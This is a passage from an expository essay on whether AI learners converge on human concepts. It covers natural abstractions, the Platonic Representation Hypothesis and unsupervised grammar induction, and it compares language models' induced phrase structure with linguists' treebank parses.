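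His argument from babies starts with the number of possible concepts. By his rough estimate, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to divide one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, and a learner that considered them all equally would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. A baby needs one or two, so babies must rule out nearly all the candidates in advance. Natural abstractions would explain how. The argument shows that people share strong expectations about what words can mean. It is weaker evidence that a very different learner would have the same expectations, because babies all have human brains.

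Wentworth once gave about a 70% chance that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He later raised this to at least 85%. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, partly because they vary so much between cultures. A network could therefore share our concept of a person without sharing our concept of what is good for a person.

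In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave a 10 to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about advanced AI, is basically right that AI systems will have concepts alien to ours. Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap in concepts that help to predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts related to action, and much less in those that depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is one of these, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand. Yudkowsky also puts human values in this last group. Phrase structure does not fit neatly into his scheme, because it comes from human minds but a language model encounters it as a regularity in its data, much as a physicist encounters electrons.

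### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell's paper deals with learners directly. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about some data but may explain the data with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has one only if her variable meets two conditions:

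- **Mediation:** once the value of the variable is fixed, the parts of the data are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** each part of the data is enough to determine the variable without the others.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the details of one portion provide no further information about the other.

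The proof assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, so it must contain everything the two parts of the data have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because it can be recovered from either part. Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy because Bob could use one part of the data as his hidden variable, and hers would then have to be recoverable from that part alone. If both learners' variables meet both conditions, each can be worked out from the other, and the learners have the same concept in different notation. Weaker versions of these results hold when the conditions are only approximately true.

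Linguists' phrases meet the conditions only in part. Suppose the two parts of the data are the words inside a phrase and the rest of the sentence. The words inside do not always determine whether they form a phrase. Klein and Manning's example is the word-class sequence in "the man in the moon". When this sequence is a constituent, it is almost always a noun phrase, but it is a constituent only 66% of the time, because in sentences like "we sent a man to the moon" the last three words attach to the verb. Mediation also fails, because verbs are strongly connected to the particular nouns they go with. "Payrolls" and "fell" remain related even after a learner knows that "Factory payrolls" is a noun phrase. Klein and Manning observed that linguists' arguments for constituents have nothing to do with this kind of independence. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a perfect predictor of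 text would have linguists' categories, although it does not rule this out.

### Why text carries linguists' units

Klein and Manning give a reason specific to language. Their constituent-context model learned many long phrases with the help of proforms, short stand-ins such as "they" that occur in the same contexts. Klein and Manning say it is "a deep fact about language" that most long constituents have proforms, and they use this to explain the model's surprising success.

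Klein and Manning found that phrases without common stand-ins were harder to learn, as the explanation implies. Prepositional phrases such as "in September" have stand-ins like "then", but these are rare. The model learned such phrases well only when it also counted the empty gaps between words. In "Payrolls fell", the gap after "fell" lies between a past-tense verb and the end of the sentence, just as "in September" does in "Payrolls fell in September". Klein and Manning suggest that the gap acts as a stand-in for the prepositional phrase, since speakers can often leave the phrase out.

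They also listed the word-class sequences that each method most often treated as constituents. Eight of their model's top ten were in the treebank's top ten, compared with six for the dependency-style PCFG they trained with the inside-outside algorithm. The two sequences their model missed were both prepositional phrases, as in "on Monday" and "for the moment". A list of the ten most frequent sequences in the text, whether or not they were constituents, included only five of the treebank's ten. Preposition plus determiner, as in "of the", was fourth on that list but only 90th among treebank constituents.

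The model did not group "of the" as a unit partly because constituents cannot overlap. If "the market" is a unit in "of the market", then "of the" cannot be one. Klein and Manning built this rule into the model, along with the assumption that units occur in characteristic contexts. The result is still good evidence for the convergence view, because neither assumption specifies which sequences are units in English. But it shows only that a learner that looks for non-overlapping units will find many of the units linguists identify, not that any good predictor will.

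### Categories of words and phrases

Linguists also sort words and phrases into categories, and a learner might recover these categories even if it bracketed sentences differently. The standard method for words is distributional clustering. A program counts which words occur immediately before and after each word, then groups words with similar counts. "Payrolls" and "profits" both tend to follow adjectives and precede verbs, so they would probably end up in the same group, even though the program contains no definition of a noun.

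By 2002, methods for discovering word classes worked well enough that Klein and Manning treated the problem as solved. They cited Finch and Chater (1994) and Schütze (1995) among several approaches that had produced fairly good clusters, but added that the clusters varied substantially in how closely they resembled traditional parts of speech.

Klein and Manning ran a similar check on phrases. They plotted the treebank's most frequent noun, verb and prepositional phrases by the contexts in which they occur, and the three types formed fairly distinct groups. When Klein and Manning plotted 150 sequences that are usually constituents alongside 150 that usually are not, the two sets were much more mixed. Contexts therefore separate one type of phrase from another better than they separate phrases from other runs of words. This suggests that the types of phrases are easier to recover than their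 boundaries, but only once someone has identified the phrases, as the treebank's annotators had for the first plot.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) looks for categories inside two language models, BERT and its predecessor ELMo. It trains a small classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about a piece of text from the model's internal representation of it. The classifier must assign the text to one of several unnamed subclasses before answering. People provide the yes-or-no labels, but the subclasses depend on what the classifier can find in the representations.

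The subclasses were stable, and some matched familiar categories. Among named entities, for instance, people's names were separate from other names. Other subclasses reflected distinctions missing from the human annotation, such as between large and small numbers, or between finer versions of the roles that a verb's main arguments play. These groupings suggest that a network can depart from an annotation scheme and still have concepts that people understand, since anyone can tell a large number from a small one. However, researchers can more easily notice and describe a grouping if they already have a concept for it, which creates a selection effect.

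### Do models' representations grow more alike?

If there is one best way to represent the world, models should become more similar to each other as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, even between models trained on different kinds of data. They think models are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produces both images and text, so they named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

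In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. With about a thousand pairs, this is about sixteen times the 0.1 matches expected by chance. Most neighbours still differed, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is due to noise or real disagreement.

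"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which reduces the options further.

Huh and colleagues also proved that convergence occurs in an idealised world where every event corresponds to exactly one image and one piece of text. They considered networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to two observations a and b approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

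PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Because the same events lie behind the images and the text, the values are the same for both, and the image and text networks learn the same similarities. Grammar induction relies on related statistics when it uses the frequency of "sickle cell" as a clue that the two words belong together. Real images and text do not match as closely. A photograph cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. More detailed captions made the similarities learned by the two kinds of model more alike, as the theory would predict.

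Most of this evidence compares models with other models, but Huh and colleagues' study of colour also includes people. They worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models trained on text. Both methods gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception. The convergence view requires this kind of match, although colour is a simple domain with only a few dimensions. Huh and colleagues also mention a less interesting explanation for human-like representations in general, which is that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning and performance.

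### Replies to the Platonic hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Larger models represent each input with more numbers, and several common measures give higher scores to longer lists of numbers, even random ones. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, one from each model, so having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

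To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and reran the comparison each time. Any remaining similarity was due to chance, so they counted only similarity above the level that shuffling usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. One standard measure compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. The correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

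Better models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in the overall arrangement, or even in how far apart they place neighbours. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure. The similarity in neighbours is still useful to the convergence view, because small groups of similar items depend on which things are neighbours. The evidence is weaker for broad categories such as "noun", because they contain thousands of words that are not close neighbours.

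Other critics object to the idea that models converge on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align, but argues that they cannot be converging to the probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in the dark. We cannot tell from correlations alone whether the state represents horses, or horses and dimly lit cows. Likewise, a cluster that matches noun phrases in newspaper text may represent something that merely coincides with noun phrases there.

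*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker view that avoids some of these problems. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both must swim fast, not because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look quite different. Likewise, learners may form similar concepts when they have similar data, goals and designs, and may form different ones when one of these changes.

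The essay's main example is image recognition. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples as a person would, but noise that a person barely notices can make it label an apple a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, the classifiers' concepts became much more like people's. To make one of these classifiers mistake an elephant for a dinosaur, an attacker had to turn the elephant green and add spikes. A network could learn the human-like concept from the same kind of data, but whether it did depended on the design.

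This weaker view fits the evidence better than the claim that nearly any learner will form human concepts. Language models have an unusual amount in common with people because they learn from text that people wrote. So agreement between models and people on phrase structure would be good evidence about systems trained on human language, but weak evidence about systems that learn mainly in other ways.

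### What convergence predicts for grammar induction

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee applies only to learners that make the same predictions, and a poor predictor may have missed the patterns that phrases would explain. On the convergence view, better predictors should therefore produce more human-like trees. This could turn out to be false, because different groupings can fit the same text equally well, as they did in Carroll and Charniak's toy corpus. If the convergence view is right, such ties should become rarer in richer text. A grammar that does not treat "the dog" as a unit would have to account separately for the fact that "it" occurs in the same places, which should make the grammar more complicated or less accurate.

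Separately trained learners should agree most where the text provides the most evidence, as with noun phrases, which pronouns can replace. They should agree less on phrases whose substitutes are rare. If learners agreed closely with each other but not with linguists, that would support the claim that learners converge but count against the claim that they converge on human concepts.

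## The case that predicting words produces different groupings

Linguists group words that behave as a unit, whereas a model trained to predict text benefits from a group only if it makes some of the words easier to predict. The two criteria often produce the same groups, as with "sickle cell", but they don't have to.

### "Walking on ice"

Carl de Marcken, in *Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar* (1995), used the phrase "walking on ice" to explain the difference. Linguists divide it into "walking" and "on ice". "On ice" can move as a unit, as in "it is on ice that I walked", but no comparable sentence moves "walking on". People can also say "they walked and jumped on ice", but "they walked on and jumped on ice" is awkward. In German, the preposition, not the verb, determines the noun's grammatical case.

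How well one word predicts another depends on their mutual information, the average number of bits that one provides about the other. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. De Marcken expected a verb and its preposition to share more information than the preposition and its noun, because the meanings of verbs and prepositions are closely connected. He did not measure this, but he worked out what would follow from it.

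In his artificial example, every sentence has three words, each drawn from eight equally likely candidates. Specifying a word takes three bits if nothing else is known. The first and second words share 1 bit of information, the second and third share 0.188 bits, and the first and third share none. A simple grammar can use the information two words share only if it puts them in the same smallest group. Grouping the first pair shortens the description of a sentence from 9 bits to 8, or 2.667 bits a word. Grouping the second pair shortens it only to 8.812 bits, or 2.937 a word. A learner looking for the shortest description would choose the first pair, which corresponds to "walking on".

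| Grammar | Bits saved per sentence | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0 | 3.000 |
| Groups "on ice" | 0.188 | 2.937 |
| Groups "walking on" | 1 | 2.667 |
| Groups "on ice" and passes on its head, "on" | 1.188 | 2.604 |

De Marcken pointed to earlier programs that had the same problem. In 1990 Magerman and Marcus built a parser that grouped words with high mutual information. They had to give it a list of sequences that it must never group, such as a noun and a preposition, which often occur together in English without forming a phrase. In 1968 Olivier wrote a program to find words in text without spaces. It found "the", but it also produced "edby", because sentences like "She was passed by the runner" put "-ed" and "by" side by side. Pereira and Schabes showed in 1992 that one PCFG could predict text at least as well as another and still bracket it much worse.

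The last row of the table shows de Marcken's solution, in which each phrase passes on its head word. The head of "on ice" is "on", so when the grammar combines the phrase with "walking", it can still use the connection between "walking" and "on". Two words can now help predict each other if they are the heads of neighbouring phrases, even when they are not in the same small group. The linguists' tree now takes 2.604 bits a word, the fewest possible without a direct connection between the first and third words.

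This puts the linguists' tree in a tie for best. A grammar that groups "walking on" and passes up "on" as the head word uses the same two connections and scores equally well. Longer sentences could break the tie, because the competing trees pass different head words to the rest of the sentence. The original mismatch therefore came from pairing prediction with a grammar that could relate only words in the same small group.

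Head words do not remove every mismatch. De Marcken saw no reason why the best predictive grammar of this type should be the one a linguist would write. In "the dog will bark", for example, many linguists treat "will" as the head of "will bark". But "bark" probably provides more information about "dog" than "will" does, so a predictive grammar would do better to use "bark" as the head of the phrase.

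Rewrite rules can also need more bits to capture a useful connection between words than the connection saves. In another of de Marcken's artificial languages, the first of four words shares one bit of information with each of the other three. A grammar that uses all three connections has to expand one of its symbols in two different ways, and specifying the choices takes at least two bits per sentence. The third connection saves only one bit, so a grammar that leaves it out fits the text better. Training can also fail to find the best grammar even when that grammar fits the text better than the others, as often happened in his three-word example.

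### Which words help language models predict each other

Large language models can use any word in a sentence to predict any other, so they lack the restriction that caused the mismatch in the simple grammar. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the words that most help these models predict each other are the ones that linguists link.

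Most of the models they used, such as BERT, learn by filling in hidden words. To score a pair of words, Hoover and colleagues hid one of them and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct word. They then hid the other word as well and recorded the probability again. The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

CPMI(a, b) = log [P(a | rest of the sentence) / P(a | rest of the sentence without b)]

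Contextualised pointwise mutual information (CPMI) scores a pair of words and, unlike ordinary pointwise mutual information, depends on the other words in the sentence. If BERT gives "realistic" in "That theory is realistic" a probability of 4% when "theory" is visible and 1% when it is hidden, the ratio is four and the score is two bits. Hoover and colleagues scored every pair of words in both directions and added the two scores. They then chose the tree of non-crossing links with the highest total score and compared it with the treebank's dependencies for 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, ignoring the direction of the links.

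| Method | Treebank links found (%) | Links between non-neighbours found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 22 | 10 |
| Link each word to the next | 49 | 0 |
| Word2Vec, which ignores context | 39 | 19 |
| BERT, larger version | 47 | 13 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 24 |
| XLNet, smaller version | 45 | 25 |
| BART | 38 | 13 |
| Ordered-neuron network, text only | 44 | 19 |
| Ordered-neuron network, text and treebank trees | 45 | 19 |

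The models did much better than chance, but none did better than linking each word to the next. Much of their success came from links between neighbouring words. The larger BERT found 81% of the treebank's links between neighbours, but only 13% of the longer ones. Klein and Manning's 2004 dependency model scored 54% on a similar test, although with the help of word classes assigned by annotators. Results in other languages were similar. Multilingual BERT scored four points higher than the neighbour rule in German and nine points lower in Korean.

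One possible explanation is that the meanings of particular words hide the grammar. "Several ravens flew out of their nests" is much more likely than "several pigs flew out of their nests", although the syntax is the same. Hoover and colleagues therefore repeated the test with word classes instead of words, using a small additional model to predict the class of a hidden word, such as noun or adjective. The scores did not improve, and the best was again 48%.

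Training on syntax did not help either. The last two rows of the table show two versions of a network designed to favour nested structure. One learned from text alone and the other also learned to reconstruct the treebank's trees, but their scores differed by only one point. This is evidence that prediction and syntax are different things, but it also limits what the test can show about a network's concepts. A low score does not prove that a network lacks linguists' trees, because it can evidently learn about them without its word-to-word predictions following them.

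Another result supports this caution. In 2020, Wu and colleagues used a similar procedure, but measured how much hiding one word changed the model's internal vector for another. Hoover and colleagues report that the resulting trees scored 52% on a set of English sentences where the CPMI trees scored 43%. The internal vectors therefore seem to contain more of the linguists' structure than the predicted probabilities do, although 52% is only about ten points above the neighbour rule.

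Statistical and grammatical links are still related. Futrell and others, in a study cited by Hoover and colleagues, found that the word classes of grammatically linked words share more information than those of unlinked words the same distance apart. But this average difference is not enough to recover the tree of a particular sentence. In the same year as Hoover and colleagues, Zhang and Hashimoto got similar numbers but were more optimistic about parsing from such predictions.

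Any two models also shared only 25% to 48% of their links, so the study provides little evidence that the models share an alternative to human syntax. The differences between them may partly reflect how they learn. XLNet learns to predict words in many different orders, which may explain why its links are less concentrated on neighbouring words than BERT's.

### Does better prediction lead to better trees?

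All these models are old, but Hoover and colleagues found little sign that a better predictor would come closer to the treebank. Their trees were no more accurate for sentences that a model predicted well than for those it predicted badly. When they followed a BERT model through training, the trees reached their best score before the predictions stopped improving.

Grammars are a more direct test, because they learn trees in order to make the text more probable. Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, showed that the probability of the text may not favour any particular tree. A small example makes the reason clear. Suppose a grammar has one phrase symbol and one word class. It starts a phrase with two words, with probability r, or extends a phrase by adding a word on the right, with probability p, or on the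 left, with probability q. The probability of a sentence of n words is then:

P(sentence) = (p + q)ⁿ⁻² × r × (the probabilities of the words)

Only the sum of p and q matters. If q is zero, every tree branches left, and if p is zero, every tree branches right. The two grammars fit any text equally well, but in English the right-branching one would match the treebank far more often.

Park and Kim proved that ties of this kind always exist when there is a single word class. Real grammars have many classes, which should help to separate the alternatives, so they tested a large grammar with 4,500 phrase symbols from 32 random starting points. The probability each trained grammar gave the text was almost uncorrelated with its F1. They also found a bias towards trees that reuse a few rules, which can have a high probability because the grammar can concentrate its probability on those rules. The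 induced trees contained fewer distinct rules than treebank trees for sentences of the same length.

Chen and colleagues tested in two ways whether grammars that give text a higher probability also parse it better. They first trained eight copies of each of five types of neural grammar, and for each sentence checked whether the copies that gave it a higher probability also parsed it better. The average correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.11. They then looked at averages over all sentences at different stages of training. Early on, grammars that gave the text a higher probability also tended to parse better, but this correlation weakened as training continued and dropped below 0.4 in the late stages.

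Earlier work had found a moderate correlation between the probability a grammar gives to text and the grammar's parsing accuracy. In *Depth-bounding is effective* (2018), Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues trained 60 grammars, some with a limit on how deeply phrases could nest. The correlation was 0.39, so probability accounted for about 15% of the variation in accuracy. Jin and colleagues called probability a noisy and unreliable guide, but good enough for a preliminary choice between grammars. Most of their grammars also beat the right-branching rule.

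These results fit a weaker version of the convergence view. A grammar that has learned almost nothing about English predicts and parses badly, so improving its predictions also improves its trees. Once it predicts fairly well, many different trees fit almost equally well, and further gains in prediction have little to do with which trees linguists would choose. Part of the late drop in correlation may occur because fully trained copies of the same grammar probably differ little in how well they predict, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

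The studies also compare grammars of similar design, so a better design might still help. Yamaki and colleagues' grammar, which is built to distinguish a phrase from its parts, did well despite training only on the probability of the text. Yamaki and colleagues argue that earlier grammars had to discover such basic facts from the weak signal this probability provides. Some of the disagreement with linguists may therefore come from poor grammar designs rather than from prediction itself.

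### Rewarding phrases that survive paraphrase

Chen and colleagues responded to the weak correlation by changing what the grammar is trained to maximise. They reasoned that a constituent carries a self-contained piece of meaning, so a writer who rephrases a sentence should tend to keep the constituent whole. Their measure, SemInfo, estimates how much of the sentence's meaning each run of words carries.

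SemInfo is based on the runs of words that stay intact when GPT-4o-mini paraphrases a sentence. It counts only the longest runs, because otherwise every fragment of a preserved phrase would count too. If a paraphrase of "Factory payrolls fell in September" contains "factory payrolls", for example, "payrolls" is not counted separately.

The score for a run of words s is roughly:

score(s) = (how often s survives in paraphrases of its own sentence) × log (N / number of sentences in the corpus that share s)

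Here N is the number of sentences in the corpus, and a sentence shares s if s is one of the longest runs it has in common with the original. The logarithm reduces the score of runs that many sentences share, such as "of the". Search engines use a similar formula to find the words that best identify a document. A tree's score is the sum of its constituents' scores.

Across copies of the same grammar, the correlation between SemInfo and F1 for individual sentences was between 0.63 and 0.93, while the correlation between the probability of the text and F1 was near zero. When Chen and colleagues trained grammars on SemInfo, they kept the probability of the text as a second goal because it made training more stable. The average gain was 13 points in English, 7.3 in French, 6.0 in Chinese and 4.9 in German. The improvement was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 combinations of grammar and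 language, although one type of grammar did slightly worse in Chinese.

Training a grammar also helped in English, where the trained grammars scored between 64.5 and 67.3. Choosing the tree with the highest SemInfo score for each sentence, without training a grammar, gave 58.3. A grammar has to use the same rules across many sentences, which probably makes it less sensitive to quirks of particular paraphrases. In German, though, choosing trees by SemInfo alone gave 50.8, and no trained grammar scored higher.

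Human constituents may depend more on meaning than on how well words predict each other. This would explain why "on ice" is a unit even if "walking" and "on" predict each other better than "on" and "ice" do. "On ice" describes a place, and a speaker can move or replace it without changing the rest of the sentence.

This conclusion calls for caution. Linguists test for constituents by moving or replacing phrases, and paraphrasing often does the same. A method that scores word sequences higher when they stay intact in paraphrases therefore already uses part of the linguists' definition, so some of its agreement with the treebank is to be expected.

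The grammars also relied on what GPT-4o-mini had learned from human writing. But GPT-4o-mini acquired much of its ability by predicting words, and it tended to keep linguists' constituents whole when it rephrased sentences, which counts in favour of convergence. The trees that Chen and colleagues recovered directly from its paraphrases scored 22 points higher than the brackets it wrote when asked. The model seems better at handling phrases as units when it writes than at describing them.

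Paraphrases also help less as grammars improve. SemInfo training raised the score of Yamaki and colleagues' grammar by only 3.5 points. A well-designed grammar apparently learns much of the same structure from word prediction alone.

### Learning languages that no people speak

If a network had the same preferences as people, it should find human languages easier to learn than artificial ones with unnatural rules. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and on three altered versions of it. Each alteration began at a marker placed at a random point in the sentence:

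- **Reversed:** the rest of the sentence runs backwards, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" becomes "The man whose dog", the marker, and then "apples likes barks".
- **Repeated:** a random word occurs 23 times before the sentence continues.
- **Shuffled:** a fixed but arbitrary code replaces every later word with another word.

They then tested whether the networks predicted a singular verb after a singular subject and a plural verb after a plural one. The networks were correct 79.3% of the time in both ordinary English and the reversed version, 73.2% in the repeated version and 75.6% in the shuffled version. None of the differences was statistically significant. To succeed in the repeated version, a network had to count the repetitions, and no known human language has such a rule.

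Mitchell and Bowers also examined which of the network's weights mattered most for each choice of verb. Two ordinary sentences with different subjects and verbs usually depended on different weights, and the similarity between those weights was close to zero. They concluded that the network had no single concept of agreement and had learned many separate cases. For an ordinary sentence and its partly reversed version, the similarity was about 0.7, which suggests that the network processed natural and unnatural structures in much the same way. But both versions used the same verb, which would raise the similarity.

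A network that can learn almost any pattern will still learn human patterns from human text, because those are the patterns in the text. Its own preferences matter most when two groupings fit the text equally well, as in Carroll and Charniak's toy corpus, because nothing else can decide between them. If the network doesn't share people's preferences, there is no reason to expect it to choose the grouping they would.

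People can learn some unnatural rules too. In a brain-imaging study by Musso and others, German speakers learned versions of Italian and Japanese with invented rules, such as placing the marker for "not" after the third word. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the participants learned the altered Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Mitchell and Bowers emphasise that participants responded faster to the natural rules, and that activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, was associated with learning the natural rules but not the unnatural ones. On this reading, people differ from the networks more in how they learn unnatural rules than in whether they can.

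Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, challenged the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, then compared how well each model predicted new sentences. English was consistently easier to predict than versions with shuffled words. Reversing sentences made much less difference, as did marking a verb's number four words after the verb instead of next to it, though the models still learned the marker's natural position faster. Kallini and colleagues think the models, like people, have a preference for information locality, meaning that words which help to predict each other should be close together.

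Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the difficult versions were simply more complex. In the hardest one, the words were in random order, so there was no order to learn. In another, each sentence length had its own arbitrary word order, so the model had to learn many languages at once. Any learner would find these harder than English, whatever its preferences. They think the versions that GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English are more informative.

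A broader test supports them. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The model learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. When the alteration swapped each pair of neighbouring words, though, it learned the real version more easily for eight of the nine languages. Different training settings may explain some of the disagreement with Kallini and colleagues, but Ziv and colleagues argue that a real preference for natural languages should not depend on such details.

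Some of these alterations are better tests of grouping than others. Reversing a whole sentence leaves every constituent intact. "September in fell payrolls Factory" still has "September in" and "payrolls Factory" as units, so it should be no harder for a learner that looks for constituents. Swapping neighbouring words breaks many constituents apart, and it made learning harder more consistently than any other alteration. That is some evidence of a preference for intact phrases, but a preference for keeping related words close together would have the same effect.

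McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated the effect of distance. They interleaved several independent sequences of symbols, so that neighbouring symbols carried no information about each other and the symbols useful for prediction were two to nine places back. GPT-2 learned all of these languages almost perfectly, but it took longer as the distance grew. A model that fills in hidden symbols instead of predicting the next one showed no such delay. The preference for nearby information may therefore come from predicting words in order, which people also do when they listen.

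Larger models seem to have weaker preferences still. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on altered English. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 5.5% higher for partly reversed sentences than for ordinary ones in the smallest model, and 2.9% higher in the largest. For the rule that moves a verb's marker four words away, the gap fell from 2.2% to 1.2%, but the gap for random word order did not shrink. Jia and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on meaning, which they can recover as long as the alteration follows a rule. But these models had already been trained on English, so they may only have learned to convert the altered sentences back into it, which is easier than learning an unnatural language from scratch.

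## Where induced trees depart from linguists' parses, and the case against the treebank as judge

Researchers who have compared induced trees with linguists' parses, construction by construction, have found some mismatches where linguists themselves disagree. In others, the induced unit may help predict words, but no linguist would defend it. Still others come from how a particular program searches for trees or reads a sentence.

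### Verbs and their neighbours

Linguists usually group a verb with its object first and then add the subject. Induced trees often group the verb with the subject instead, especially if the subject is a pronoun. For "The screen was a sea of red", the treebank has [[The screen] [was [[a sea] [of red]]]]. Klein and Manning's constituent-context model produced [[[The screen] was] [[a sea] [of red]]]. Four of the five constituents match, so the sentence scores 80 F1 even though the induced tree has no verb phrase.

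The subject-verb groups probably came from the model's starting trees more than from the text. *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction* (Klein and Manning, 2002) describes a revised model that began from different trees, and the groups disappeared. If all binary trees are equally likely at the start, most are fairly balanced, which favours joining the subject to the verb over building a long verb phrase. The new starting trees came from splitting each sentence at random points, which produces more lopsided trees.

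Klein and Manning also point out that a simple dependency grammar cannot learn whether the subject or the object joins the verb first, because it uses the same rules for both orders and so always assigns both trees the same probability. Even when trained on the treebank's own trees, such a grammar scored only 53.5 on short sentences, lower than the right-branching rule.

Cao and colleagues found the same mistake in their constituency-test parser, which grouped the subject with the verb in "[they 're] squaring off". Few of their tests accept verb phrases, so the parser had weaker evidence for them. It also produced "they want [to work] a lot", where the treebank groups "work a lot". "They want it a lot" is acceptable, so "to work" passes a substitution test, while "work a lot" fails nearly all the tests. Learning to predict words corrected most of these errors. When Cao and colleagues trained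 a recurrent neural network grammar on the parser's trees and then let it continue learning from plain text, the subject-verb mistakes fell by 81% and the "to work" mistakes by 95%.

Induced trees also regularly differ from the treebank on modal verbs such as "will" and "can". In "Payrolls will fall in September", a treebank-style parse groups the words after the subject as [will [fall [in September]]]. Klein and Manning's model tends to group the modal with the main verb first, as in [[will fall] [in September]]. In an error analysis of the revised model, Klein and Manning (2005) list "will be" as the second most common group that the model produced and the treebank lacked.

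The model also tends to attach a preposition to the verb before it, as in "[fell in] September", which Klein and Manning regard as more serious. This is the same kind of grouping as de Marcken's "walking on", so it fits the prediction view, although Klein and Manning did not test whether prediction caused it.

Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, examined a network that learns to predict the next word and stores longer-lasting information in separate parts of its memory. The amount it forgets before a word serves as a clue to the size of the unit that has just ended. Zhang split each sentence where the network forgot most, then split the parts in the same way. (This procedure has a bias of its own, apart from anything the network has learned.)

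In the treebank, "before prices stabilize" is a clause within a longer sentence. The network made its highest split just before "stabilize" and grouped "before prices" with the preceding words, so the clause was not a constituent in its tree. Zhang checked 30 subordinate clauses in trees from five trained copies of the network. The highest split came right before the main verb in 67% to 90% of the clauses, depending on the copy, but in none of them in the treebank.

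Zhang suggests that the network makes this mistake because it reads from left to right. When it reaches "after", its input doesn't yet show whether a clause will follow or only a phrase such as "after 2 hours". A verb, by contrast, almost always starts a verb phrase. If this is right, a network that had access to the whole sentence might not make the mistake, even if it also learned by predicting words.

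### Inside noun phrases

Klein and Manning's model often finds more structure in a noun phrase than the treebank marks, as in [two [hard drives]]. They say this analysis is widely considered better than the treebank's. But the model also splits long strings of nouns into several noun phrases, and it often fails to group "vice president" or "interest rates".

Possessives are less clear. The treebank attaches the possessive ending to the owner, as in "[the company 's] stock", while the model groups it with the noun that follows, like a determiner, as in "[the company] ['s stock]". Linguists have argued for both analyses.

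Zhang's network identified many whole noun phrases but often missed their parts. In "the white shirt and blue jeans", the treebank marks "white shirt" and "blue jeans" as the two joined items. The network found only 27% of such items, compared with 17% for random splitting. In "Secretary of State James Baker", the treebank marks "Secretary of State" as a unit within the noun phrase. The network found 6% of such units, while random splitting found 22%.

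Zhang suggests that the network keeps "white shirt" in memory because it helps predict what follows "and", which may be another colour and item of clothing. The trees depend on what the network forgets, so they miss the boundary. Prediction could plausibly work against the human grouping here, but Zhang did not test this explanation, and the splits looked random, with no consistent alternative grouping.

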